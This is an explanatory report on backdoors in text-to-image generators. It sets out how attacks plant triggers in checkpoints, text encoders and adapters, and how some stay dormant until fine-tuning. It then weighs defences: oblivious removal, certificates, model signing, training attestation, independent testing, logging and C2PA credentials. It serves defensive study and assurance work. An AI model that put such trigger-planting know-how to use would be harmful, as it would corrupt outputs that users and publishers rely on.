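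Neither result means that a particular backdoor is hard to find. Rickrolling, EvilEdit and BadT2I come with no proof that they are undetectable, and practical detectors often catch them. Some provably hidden backdoors also have weaknesses. In the 2022 scheme based on lattice problems, the company triggers the backdoor by adding the same secret numbers to every input. An investigator who obtained one altered input and its original could recover those numbers by subtraction.

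Fine-tuning may not remove a determined attacker's backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a neural network, with one extra layer and the same outputs, so that ordinary gradient-based training never changes it. But a publisher that fine-tuned such a model on its house style would soon notice that the training had no effect.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

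*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that works even when the backdoor is undetectable. They compare it to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The defence relies on knowing something about the correct answers, which the attacker can't control.

Their simplest theorem concerns a model that estimates a number from $n$ measurements. The inputs are spread evenly over a bounded region without dents or holes, and the correct answers nearly follow a linear rule. The model must be accurate on most ordinary inputs, which the defender can check with a random sample. The attacker may choose the input $x^*$ and the model's answer to it.

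Suppose the right answer at $x^*$ is 10, but the backdoor makes the model return 50. The defence works as follows:

1. The software picks a random point $x$ in the region and draws a line from $x^*$ through it. In this example, $x$ is 4 units from $x^*$.

2. It picks a second point, $x'$, on the same line, 5 units from $x^*$. It chooses the distance so that $x'$, considered alone, is also a typical random input. Choosing evenly along the line would be a mistake. In many dimensions nearly all of the region lies far from any given point, so an even choice would land near $x^*$ too often, where the attacker may have tampered with the answers.

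3. It gives the model both points and gets 18 and 20. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of ordinary inputs, both answers are right at least 98 per cent of the time.

4. It extends the straight line through those answers back to $x^*$:

$$y^* = 18 - 4\times\frac{20-18}{5-4} = 10$$

5. It repeats the process with new random points and takes the median, so that a few wrong answers have no effect.

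The software never runs the model on $x^*$, so the planted answer of 50 doesn't matter. But small errors grow. If the model had returned 18.1 and 19.9, the result would have been 10.9. To guarantee an answer within $\delta$ of the clean rule, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs. With 1,000 measurements, the model's error on those inputs can be at most 1/20,000 of the error the defender will accept in the answer.

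Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved three further results:

| What the right answers nearly follow | Inputs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A linear rule with harmless random noise | Spread evenly over a region, as above | Errors grow more slowly, and the attacker can't push the average answer up or down; needs some fresh, correctly labelled data |
| A polynomial of degree $d$ | Spread evenly over a region, as above | Works on one input at a time, but errors can grow roughly as $(nd^2)^d$ |
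| A "Fourier-heavy" rule, a class that includes shallow decision trees | Lists of yes-or-no values, all equally likely | Produces a whole clean model, practically independent of the attacker's choices |

No theorem of this kind covers image generation. Prompts don't fill an even region of space, and no simple rule gives the right picture of a village square. The same researchers show that some such structure is necessary: if the right answers have no pattern, cleaning a suspect model takes about as much data as training a new one.

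PEPPER, the prompt-rewriting defence by Chew and colleagues, also works without finding the trigger, but it has no proof. An attack that covers similar phrases can still work after the rewriting, whereas the linear method gets its answers from random inputs that the attacker couldn't single out in advance.

### When defence is possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked a slightly easier question. Their defender doesn't have to judge a whole model, only whether a particular input is a trigger. They describe a game for models that answer yes or no:

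1. The attacker chooses the kind of inputs the model will receive and an original model $f$.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from those inputs.
3. The attacker builds a model $f^*$ that gives a different answer at $x^*$ but agrees with $f$ on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best possible chance of winning is

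$$\max\!\Big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can give every possible combination of answers. The defender wins reliably only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$. A backdoor that affects fewer inputs is therefore easier to catch in this game. The defender infers the original answer at the suspicious input from the model's answers to other inputs, and the backdoor has changed fewer of those.

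Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with realistic computing power can defend against backdoors whenever the class of models is efficiently learnable from examples. For small decision trees with evenly spread inputs, defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small programs (formally, polynomial-size circuits). Large neural networks are probably closer to those programs than to decision trees, though the theorem doesn't establish whether any particular design can be defended.

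The game also differs from the publisher's situation because its trigger is chosen at random, whereas whoever planted the festival backdoor chose "harvest festival" deliberately. Christiano and colleagues needed the random choice because an attacker who could choose the trigger could hide a backdoor too easily.

### What a certificate would have to specify

Researchers already issue mathematical certificates for classifiers, mostly by a method called randomized smoothing. The software adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how far someone could alter the input without changing that answer. *Text-CRS* (2023), which adapts the method to text classifiers, gives the distance as

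$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of copies that give the most common and second most common answers, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the answer cannot change within a distance of 0.64.

The certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, but the answer can still be wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt every answer near a chosen input, and smoothing then returns the attacker's answer. The certificate could even look strong, because all the noisy copies would agree.

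A certificate for a generator would need to cover pictures instead of labels. It might promise that for a prompt $y$ and every altered prompt $y'$ in a set $B(y)$,

$$\Pr_z\big[d\big(M(y',z),\,M(y,z)\big)\le\kappa\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

where $M$ is the generator and both pictures start from the same noise $z$. Someone has to choose three things:

- **The set of triggers, $B(y)$.** An invisible character shouldn't change the picture, so the promise makes sense for that kind of trigger. But adding "harvest festival" should change it, and an honest generator would break the promise.
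- **The distance between images, $d$.** A pixel-by-pixel measure would barely register a small slogan.
- **The tolerated change, $\kappa$.** If the certificate allows an average change of 1 per cent per pixel, a patch covering 0.15 per cent of the picture will always pass. A much stricter limit might reject harmless variation.

The choice of triggers can make a true certificate nearly useless. Suppose the publisher's backdoor needs both "harvest" and "festival", and a certifier examines the prompt "a village square at the summer fair". He tries replacing each word in turn, but no single replacement produces the slogan, including "harvest fair" and "summer festival". He correctly certifies that no one-word change to this prompt produces it. An illustrator then changes two words, types "a village square at the harvest festival", and gets the slogan.

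With CLIP's vocabulary, this prompt has about 343,000 one-word variations. Generating one picture of each would take about a month on a single graphics card, and doing the same for the roughly 50 billion two-word variations would take nearly 12,000 years.

Certifying every possible prompt against one-word changes would also cover phrases, because if no single change moved the picture by more than $\kappa$, two changes could move it by at most $2\kappa$. But no useful generator could meet that condition, since replacing "village" with "city" ought to produce a very different picture.

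### Certificates for generators so far

No one appears to have published a certified defence against backdoors in diffusion models. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) sorts defences for text-to-image models by whether they act on training, the model or its input, and has no category for certified ones.

Some related certificates exist. *Cert-LAS* (2026) certifies that an owner's watermark in a text-to-image model will survive limited changes to the weights. This is almost the reverse of what the publisher needs, because it guarantees that something hidden in the model is hard to remove. *ProTIP* (2024) verifies how text-to-image models respond to random changes, whereas an attacker chooses a trigger deliberately. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) gives a joint guarantee for limited changes to text and images, but the guarantee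 applies to a safety classifier, which judges content instead of generating it.

Smoothing is difficult to extend to prompts because words have no obvious equivalent of a small amount of random noise. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which certifies models that answer questions about pictures, leaves this as an open problem.

Certification software can also be compromised. Some certification methods use a diffusion model to remove noise from images before passing them to a classifier. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) showed that a backdoor in that diffusion model could reduce the classifier's certified accuracy by more than 40 per cent.

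The publisher can still prove some useful things by limiting the generator's inputs. A few lines of code can delete every character outside the basic Latin alphabet, which guarantees that a Cyrillic "o" never reaches the generator but also removes the "ë" from a name like Zoë. An operator with a fixed list of prompts can also fix the starting noise, so that an editor can check every image the generator will produce.

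## What would assurance require beyond removal?

Nobody can certify that a generator has no trigger, so the publisher has to combine weaker kinds of evidence. Safety engineers do this for railways and nuclear plants, which nobody can prove safe either, by writing an assurance case. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is fit for a stated use, with evidence for each claim.

Suppose the publisher has retired its repaired model and set up a new illustration service on its own computer. The service combines a fresh copy of Stable Diffusion XL with one adapter, which a contractor trained on 200 of the publisher's illustrations so that the service draws in the house style.

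### An assurance case for the illustration service

The technician first writes the top claim, that the service is fit for illustrating novels and feature articles provided that an editor approves each picture before publication. He then excludes news, pictures of real people, technical or medical diagrams, and images for training other models. The claim applies only to prompts from the publisher's staff and to this combination of files, and it lapses if anybody changes any of the files.

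The claim is easier to support because it is worded narrowly. An odd detail in a drawing of a village fair would embarrass the publisher, but the technician would need much stronger evidence before letting the service draw diagrams for a nursing textbook.

Six smaller claims support the top one:

| Claim | Evidence | Point of entry covered | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The files are the ones their makers released | Hashes and signatures | Altered copies of the checkpoint, text encoders or adapter | A maker who planted a backdoor before signing |
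| The contractor trained the adapter only on the publisher's pictures | A record of the training, or a repeat of it | Fine-tuning and shared adapters | A forged record, or altered pictures in the training set |
| The software that loads and runs the model is sound | A component list and current versions | Loading software | A flaw that nobody has reported |
| The service rarely alters pictures for the prompts that illustrators write | Independent tests and comparison with another generator | Scraped data, checkpoint, text encoders and adapter | A trigger outside the tests, or a target that testers don't recognise |
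| Somebody would probably notice an altered picture before it did harm | Trials of the screening, image checks and editing | All of them | A change that looks like an ordinary artistic choice |
| The publisher could stop the service and recover | A log and a reserve model that works | All of them | A reserve model with the same backdoor |

The table leaves out hosted services because the publisher runs the generator itself. The last column lists the problematic conditions the technician should check for. If any of them holds, he has to find other evidence or withdraw the claim.

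### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single weight gives a completely different result. If the developer publishes the checkpoint's hash, the technician can calculate the hash of his download and compare the two. But an intruder who could replace the checkpoint on the developer's page could probably replace the hash too.

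A digital signature makes this harder, because the intruder would also need the developer's private key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation. Signing and checking a model takes four steps:

1. The developer's software calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder, including the weights and settings.
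2. It writes the hashes into a list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key and saves the signature in a separate file.
4. The technician's software checks the signature with the matching public key, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

The manifest should cover the whole folder. The Rickrolling attack, for example, hides its backdoor in the text encoder, so a signature on the image network alone would not cover it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers commonly sign only some of the files in a release and leave templates and settings open to tampering.

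The developer's signature can't cover the contractor's adapter, so the publisher should make and sign its own manifest of the complete combination. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a new signature whenever somebody fine-tunes or converts a model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that signing is harder for services that combine adapters on demand, because the combination can change from one request to the next.

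CoSAI also advises users to check the signature just before loading the model, since someone could alter the files after the download. The check need not be slow. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found that calculating hashes during the download added less than 0.1 per cent to delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added up to 53 per cent.

The first adopters of model signing are companies that distribute models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a podcast interview, Maruseac says that Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models, creates a signature at upload and checks it on its own servers. He doesn't name Civitai or Hugging Face, the main sites for image adapters, as adopters. He says PyTorch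 and similar software could check signatures automatically in the future, but Kliukovkin reports that operators still have to arrange the check themselves when they deploy a model.

If a file has no signature, the technician can record its hash when he first downloads it and refuse to load any file that doesn't match. This would catch a later substitution, but it wouldn't show that the first download was genuine.

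### A valid signature on a backdoored adapter

Suppose a dishonest employee at the contractor adds the festival backdoor to the adapter before the contractor signs it and sends it to the publisher. When the technician checks the adapter, verification succeeds because the hashes match and the key belongs to the contractor. An illustrator who later asks for a harvest festival still gets an image containing the slogan.

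The check worked correctly. The signature shows that somebody with the contractor's key signed the adapter and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show what the contractor's employee did on Monday. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

After the slogan appears, the signature still shows the publisher that neither its own staff nor the delivery service altered the file, so the investigation can start with the contractor. If the contractor had also signed the adapter as soon as training finished, a difference between that version and Tuesday's would show that somebody tampered with it in between. CoSAI recommends early signatures for this reason.

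A signature protects users only if they check whose it is. An attacker can upload an altered checkpoint under a convincing name and sign it with their own key, and the signature will still be valid. Maruseac says in the OpenSSF interview that security researchers have uploaded malicious copies of Meta's Llama language models to show that users can't rely on a familiar name.

To save memory, people often run a quantised copy of a model, with its weights rounded to fewer digits. The person who makes the copy usually has no connection with the developer, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that this person can sign a backdoored copy just as validly as a clean one.

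Remaking the compressed copy from the original model and comparing the result with the distributed copy would expose such tampering. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most popular repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded everything needed to do this. They then tried to remake files from four repositories of language models. The published details weren't enough to reproduce any of the files in the main compressed format, but when the researchers supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven of the eight compressed files exactly on a standard processor.

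Better records could therefore solve much of this problem. But an exact match shows only that nobody tampered with the model during compression. If the original weights contain a backdoor, a faithful copy will too.

### Build records and component lists

A build record describes how a file was produced, with which software and from what inputs. SLSA's *Build* grades these records for ordinary software. At level 1, a record exists but is easy to forge. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 also protects against tampering during the build, by keeping the signing key away from the people who run the build.

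For the adapter, the build is the training run. A level 3 service would stop the dishonest employee from changing the record, but not from giving the service altered pictures to train on. The record would then correctly list those pictures as inputs, and someone at the publisher would have to notice that they had been altered.

A component list is more like the ingredients on a food packet. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of seven countries, published a voluntary minimum for AI systems. It has seven groups of entries:

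- the list itself
- the system as a whole
- models, including their hashes, training and descent from earlier models
- datasets
- infrastructure
- security
- performance

The AI list supplements the general software list, which national agencies updated in July 2026 in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*.

Component lists are most useful when somebody discovers a problem elsewhere. If researchers announced that a popular text encoder contained a backdoor, a publisher with three generators and a dozen adapters could use its lists to find the affected ones in minutes. It could find those that depend on old versions of the diffusers library in the same way.

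*Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that component lists don't record who made a change or whether anybody reviewed it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating build records or component lists as proof that a system is safe.

Records of training data vary even more in value. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the signed metadata behind content credentials to datasets and models, so users can detect later changes. For a base model, such a record might list billions of pictures that nobody will review. For the adapter, it would list only 200. The publisher has the originals in its archive, so the technician can compare the hashes in a few seconds and find any picture the contractor altered, even if a person would have missed the change.

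### Evidence about the training itself

A list of training pictures doesn't prove that the contractor used only those. The most direct check is to repeat the training and compare the results, but two runs on the same pictures usually give slightly different weights.

The difference comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, each 0.4 disappears in rounding and the answer is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics cards add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the resulting rounding differences build up over thousands of training steps.

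In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Gensyn removed the differences by fixing the order of every calculation. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters and published the training data, the code and a hash for each step. Anyone can audit the training by repeating any step on an ordinary computer, which should give exactly the same numbers. Fixing the order made training about five times slower than with standard software.

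But checking a few steps isn't enough. The model was trained on 400 billion tokens, at about 4.7 million per step, so training took roughly 85,000 steps. An attacker who edited the weights once, as EvilEdit does, could corrupt only one step. Auditors who repeated 1,000 random steps would have only a 1.2 per cent chance of including it. Donaghy and colleagues plan to divide all the steps among many volunteers.

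*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that gives the trainer more of the work. Software fingerprints the weights before and after every training step and checks that the fingerprint at the end of one step matches the one at the start of the next. It also repeats randomly chosen steps to check that the trainer followed the declared procedure. On a language model with 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19 per cent to the training time and 11 per cent to the memory use. The fast version relies on a disguised program on the trainer's own computer and assumes that a dishonest trainer can't tamper with it, but a determined attacker might be able to.

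Another approach relies on special processors that can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of what ran there, a process called attestation. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used a protected Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics card to attest the fine-tuning of language models, among other tasks. The method added less than 11 per cent to the running time of common operations.

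Most older protected processors have no protected graphics card, which makes it hard to train a large model entirely inside them, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026). *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that protected computing can add substantial overhead to training even with newer equipment. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on the hardware, which matters if the contractor owns the machine and can open its case.

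Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data in it, and they need no special hardware. Proving training is harder than proving a single output because training involves many more calculations, and Liu and Sharma consider existing methods usually too slow for practical use. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) suggests starting with adapters, since the large base model stays fixed.

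*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids most of the work of proving how a model was trained by proving how well the finished model performs instead. Such a proof is weak evidence against backdoors, since a backdoored model also performs well on ordinary inputs.

| Method | What it can show | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | Each repeated step used the declared data and procedure | Training about 5 times slower |
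| Fingerprints with random repetition | Undeclared changes are unlikely | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Attested hardware | A particular program ran on particular data | Under 11% more time for common operations, plus the overhead of protected computing |
| Proof of performance | The finished model performs as claimed on the auditor's inputs | Doesn't grow with the number of training steps |

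Researchers tested all four methods on language models, and apparently nobody has published a text-to-image generator with evidence of this kind. The publisher also can't obtain a step-by-step training record for Stable Diffusion XL now, because somebody would have had to keep it during training. The assurance case for the base checkpoint therefore has to depend on tests of its behaviour.

The adapter is much easier to assure. Training it on 200 pictures is a small job, so the technician could do it himself, which would remove the contractor as a possible attacker. Alternatively, the publisher could rent a protected machine and have the contractor train on it. Either way, the pictures would have to be clean, because all these methods would confirm that the training was honest even if the pictures were poisoned.

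### Independent tests

Someone who did not build the service should test it. If the contractor chose the test prompts, a dishonest employee could pick a trigger that appeared in none of the prompts. The publisher should take prompts from its illustrators' past work and keep the list private.

The technician wants to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 pictures contain a visible alteration. The calculation used for the repaired model gives the number of independent trials, $n$, that he must run without a failure for 95 per cent confidence:

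$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 29{,}956$$

The publisher therefore needs about 30,000 pictures without a failure. One confirmed slogan would end the test, because it would reveal a backdoor and he should stop using the files.

The model may still alter some pictures even if testing finds none. If the illustrators generate 60,000 pictures a year, a rate just under 1 in 10,000 would mean nearly six altered pictures a year. The result also depends on how reliably the checker detects alterations. If the checking software misses half of all slogans, 30,000 clean reports rule out only rates above about 1 in 5,000.

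The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the sample, so a model with a backdoor triggered by an invisible character could pass every trial. The technician should therefore add prompts with look-alike letters, unusual spellings, the titles of the publisher's books and popular endings such as "4K, high quality". He should report these results separately, because the added prompts do not represent ordinary use.

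### Comparison with another generator

A tester needs some idea of what an unaltered picture would look like, which the technician can get from a generator that an unrelated developer trained on different data. He gives both generators the same prompts and compares how often each feature appears. Individual pictures will always differ, but we would not expect an unaltered generator to print the same slogan in every picture of a harvest festival.

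This method can reveal a planted bias if testers choose the right prompts. In 20 pictures of presidents writing, for example, a tester would expect about 2 bald men in red ties from a clean copy of Stable Diffusion XL and about 13 from the copy that Naseh and colleagues backdoored.

Generators without backdoors also produce different images, so a difference between two generators' outputs is a reason to investigate, not proof of tampering. Agreement doesn't rule out tampering either, because both developers may have scraped the same poisoned images or used the same compromised text encoder.

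The technician can test the adapter more precisely by running Stable Diffusion XL with and without it, starting from the same noise. The adapter should change a drawing's style but not its subject. MasqLoRA, which drew a cat when asked for a cool car, would fail this test, but only if the prompts included "cool car".

### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the exact combination of model and adaptations tested. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, an attack on image classifiers. The attacker hides a backdoor in a base model, and it stays dormant until somebody adapts the model by a method called prompt learning. In one test, the trigger worked on 0.10 per cent of pictures before adaptation, the same as in a clean model. After adaptation, it worked nearly 99 per cent of the time in standard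 tests.

Most of the backdoored models passed six published defences while the backdoor was dormant. The attack depends on a particular way of adapting a classifier, and the researchers demonstrated it only in a laboratory. But a publisher that scanned an image generator's checkpoint, added an adapter and relied on the earlier scan would miss a similar backdoor.

The technician should therefore test again after any change to the weights, adapter, text encoders, loading software or prompt-rewriting tool. This includes changes to the adapter's strength, which controls how much the adapter alters the model. After a minor update, he might run 3,000 prompts overnight before letting illustrators use the service, and finish the full test over the following days. He should reuse some prompts so that he can compare versions, and write new ones for the rest.

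The technician also needs a reserve model in case a test fails. The previous version is the quickest to restore, but it may contain the same backdoor if only the adapter has changed. The repaired festival model is an even worse choice because it is more likely than most to contain a second backdoor. The best reserve is a generator from an unrelated source that he has already tested and stored with its hashes.

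An adapter made for Stable Diffusion XL won't normally work on a generator of a different design, so the reserve needs its own, or the illustrators will have to accept a plainer style for a while. The technician should practise the switch once or twice a year to make sure it works.

### Controls while the service is running

Prompt screening is the first control while the model is in use. The service can remove invisible characters from prompts and send any prompt flagged by a detector such as NDDL to the reserve model.

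Software can compare the finished picture with the prompt. A model that answers questions about images can easily detect that the picture shows a cat when the user requested a car. It can also look for writing or logos that nobody requested. But the comparison gives no reason to flag a president's red tie if the prompt didn't mention his clothes.

How closely an editor reviews a picture should depend on what would happen if it were wrong. An internal mood board may need no review, while one editor can approve a drawing inside a novel. For a book cover, a second editor might look at a dozen versions together, which makes a repeated mark easier to see, as it did for GPT-4o in the test by Jang and colleagues.

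The table gives a rough judgement of what each control can catch. Nobody appears to have tested all four on the same backdoors.

| Control | Cat in place of a car | Small slogan or logo | Bald president in a red tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt screening | Often | Sometimes | Untested |
| Software that compares picture and request | Nearly always | Sometimes | Rarely |
| An editor who sees one picture | Nearly always | Sometimes | Rarely |
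| Comparing many pictures in the log | Nearly always | Usually, if the phrase recurs | Only if the phrase recurs often |

Only the log gives the publisher a reasonable chance of catching a planted bias. For each picture, the service should record the prompt as the illustrator typed it, the prompt that reached the generator, the starting noise, the hashes of the files and the name of the person who approved the result. Software can then label what the pictures contain and look for features that appear unusually often with particular words.

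Suppose the software checks 1,000 common word pairs for 50 features each, or 50,000 combinations. Chance alone will produce some odd patterns among that many, so the software needs a strict limit. If the log contains 40 pictures of presidents writing, a clean model would give about 5 bald men in red ties. The chance of it giving 18 or more is about 1 in 5 million, so a limit of 18 would rarely cause a false alarm even across all 50,000 combinations. The backdoored model would give about 26 and would reach the limit more than 99 per cent of the time.

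Weaker biases would often go undetected. For example, 40 pictures would usually be too few to distinguish the planted bias towards old people from chance under an equally strict limit. The technician also needs to know how often a clean model produces each feature, which he can estimate from the reserve generator.

The log is equally important once somebody finds a problem. If a reader reports the slogan, the publisher should switch to the reserve model and keep an untouched copy of the suspect files. The technician can then search the log for every prompt containing "harvest festival", find out which of the resulting pictures the publisher has used, and regenerate a few to confirm the cause. The editors can correct or withdraw the published pictures, and the technician can warn the contractor and any site that distributes the file. Because logs may contain confidential plans for books, the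 publisher should restrict access and delete old entries.

### Is all this worth the trouble?

A small publisher that wants only a few illustrations could reasonably object that this much security work is excessive and might cost more than hiring an illustrator. Most of its pictures are harmless, and nobody has documented a backdoor in a generator that people were using.

Much of the work is cheap, however. Checking hashes takes minutes, and a single graphics card can generate the test pictures in a few days. Paying staff to review pictures and investigate alarms costs more. A publisher with little at stake could record the hashes, keep a log and a reserve model, have an editor approve each picture, and make no claim about 1 failure in 10,000. Its assurance case would fit on one page. A company that wants to generate medical training data should expect to spend far more, or conclude that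 it can't support the claim and shouldn't use the generator.

The more serious objection is that assurance cases can become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe and treated the task as a paperwork exercise. The publisher could easily do the same by filling the evidence column with valid signatures without checking who signed what.

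One remedy is to test the controls with a known backdoor. Somebody other than the technician could put a harmless one in an isolated copy of the service without telling the editors what to look for. If 15 of 20 altered pictures reach the final page, the claim that somebody would probably notice is false, even if the paperwork is complete. The publisher could then improve the checks or limit the service to mood boards.

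## What do content labels and the law guarantee about a generated image?

The publisher's readers see at most a label showing where a picture came from, not the publisher's assurance case. Such labels have become more common, partly because European law now requires them, but a label can be accurate even when a backdoor has altered the picture.

### How content credentials work

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of more than 300 organisations and individuals, writes the specification for content credentials. When the publisher's service finishes a picture, it can attach a credential in four steps:

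1. The software writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions. For a newly generated picture, C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) requires at least the time of creation, the tool that made it and a code for its source, such as a trained model.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture and adds it as another assertion, called the hard binding.
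3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It stores the assertions, claim and signature together in a manifest, usually inside the image file.

Anyone who receives the picture can check the manifest. Write $x$ for the picture, $h$ for the hash in the hard binding, $c$ for the claim, $s$ for the signature and $k$ for the signer's public key. The checking software requires that

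$$\mathrm{Verify}_k(c,\,s)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad H(x)=h$$

The first condition fails if somebody has changed the claim, and the second if somebody has changed the picture.

The software also has to identify the key's owner. It uses a certificate that the signer gets from a certificate authority, and C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it trusts. C2PA also runs a conformance programme, in which makers of signing tools supply evidence that they protect the signing key and the software around it (C2PA, 2025). But a tool that fully protects its key could still run a backdoored adapter.

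Many websites discard credentials when they resize a picture. An invisible watermark, a pattern in the pixels that software can read, can help recover them. Some generators produce the watermark as part of the picture, while other services add it afterwards. It usually holds an identifier that software can use to find a stored copy of the manifest. If there is no watermark, the software can search by fingerprint, a summary of what the picture looks like. Fingerprints can also match similar pictures, so C2PA recommends that a person check the result. These watermarks differ from the ones that owners hide in a model's weights to prove that a copy is theirs.

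### A valid credential on the festival picture

Suppose the contractor's adapter contains the festival backdoor, and an illustrator asks for "a village square during the harvest festival". The generator draws the festival with the slogan in the corner. The service adds a watermark, calculates the hash and signs a manifest, which correctly records that the service's generator made the picture at 10.14 on Tuesday.

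A designer then brightens the picture, and her software adds a second manifest that refers to the first and records a human edit. C2PA's format can also mark which region of a picture somebody changed, but there is no such change to record for the slogan because nobody added it in an edit.

The magazine posts the picture online, and the website strips out the credential. A suspicious reader uses the watermark to recover the manifest. The signatures are valid and the certificates come from trusted authorities. If the website also resized the picture, the stored hash won't match the reader's copy. The hash will still match the publisher's original, but that contains the slogan too.

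Neither condition in the formula involves the prompt. The service can put the prompt in the manifest, where the signature protects it from later changes, but the checking software still doesn't compare the image with the prompt. C2PA acknowledges that credentials don't establish whether provenance data is "true", only that it is well formed, comes from a trusted signer and hasn't been tampered with.

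The format also has a field for human involvement. One possible value, in Google's published code for this part of the specification (Google, 2026), is "human_validated". If an editor missed the slogan and approved the picture, the service could truthfully record that a person had validated it.

Credentials reveal tampering after signing. If a hacker pasted the slogan onto the finished picture on the magazine's server, the hash would no longer match. But if malicious loading software stamped the slogan on before the service signed the picture, the credential would be valid, because the hash covers whatever picture the signing software received.

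A valid credential could therefore make the publisher's mistake worse. When a reader complains about the slogan, the publisher can point to signed evidence that nobody altered the picture after it left the generator. That evidence is correct, but it could lead both of them to stop looking for the real cause.

### Finding affected pictures later

Credentials become much more useful once somebody has found the backdoor. The publisher can search its own log for affected pictures, but not the files of a partner magazine, a picture agency or a developer who has collected generated images to train a classifier. If the copies still have their credentials, these others can search their own files.

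Suppose the publisher has released 6,000 generated pictures, 900 of them made with the bad adapter. Eight of those 900 came from prompts containing the trigger "harvest festival". If the credentials name only the illustration service, a partner has to check every picture it received. If they also identify the adapter, the partner can start with the 900, and if they include the prompts, it can withdraw the eight immediately. It should still check the other 892, since the adapter may have a second trigger.

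A useful recall therefore depends on details that C2PA mostly leaves optional:

| Information | Status in C2PA's 2026 guide | Use in a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Time and tool | Required | Narrows the search to a period and a service |
| Model type | Required if the tool adds an AI disclosure, which is optional | Very little, since thousands of models are diffusion models |
| Model name and identifier | Optional | Finds pictures from a particular checkpoint |
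| Adapter | Not mentioned, but tools can add custom fields | Finds pictures from a particular adapter |
| Prompt, starting noise and settings | Optional | Finds triggered prompts and lets a technician regenerate the picture |

The service should record the hash of each model and adapter file it loaded, not just its name, along with the adapter's strength.

When someone uses an old picture in a new one, the C2PA specification lets their software delete some of the old picture's assertions, but never the list of actions or the hard binding. The technician should therefore put the adapter's hash in a custom field of the "created" action, which these rules protect from deletion.

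C2PA warns that prompts recorded in a credential may contain personal information, and a prompt for a book cover could also give away the plot. The publisher could instead put a record number in the credential and keep the prompt in its own log. Partners would then have to ask the publisher which of the 900 pictures came from festival prompts, but it could answer within minutes.

Customers of a hosted service have less choice about content credentials. Adobe's *C2PA metadata in AI Assistant*, for example, explains that the company attaches them automatically when its marketing assistant generates an image. This saves customers work, but the provider decides what to record.

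### The duty to mark generated images

Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to make generated content detectable as AI-generated. It also requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to disclose deepfakes and certain kinds of generated text. Providers must mark images in a machine-readable form.

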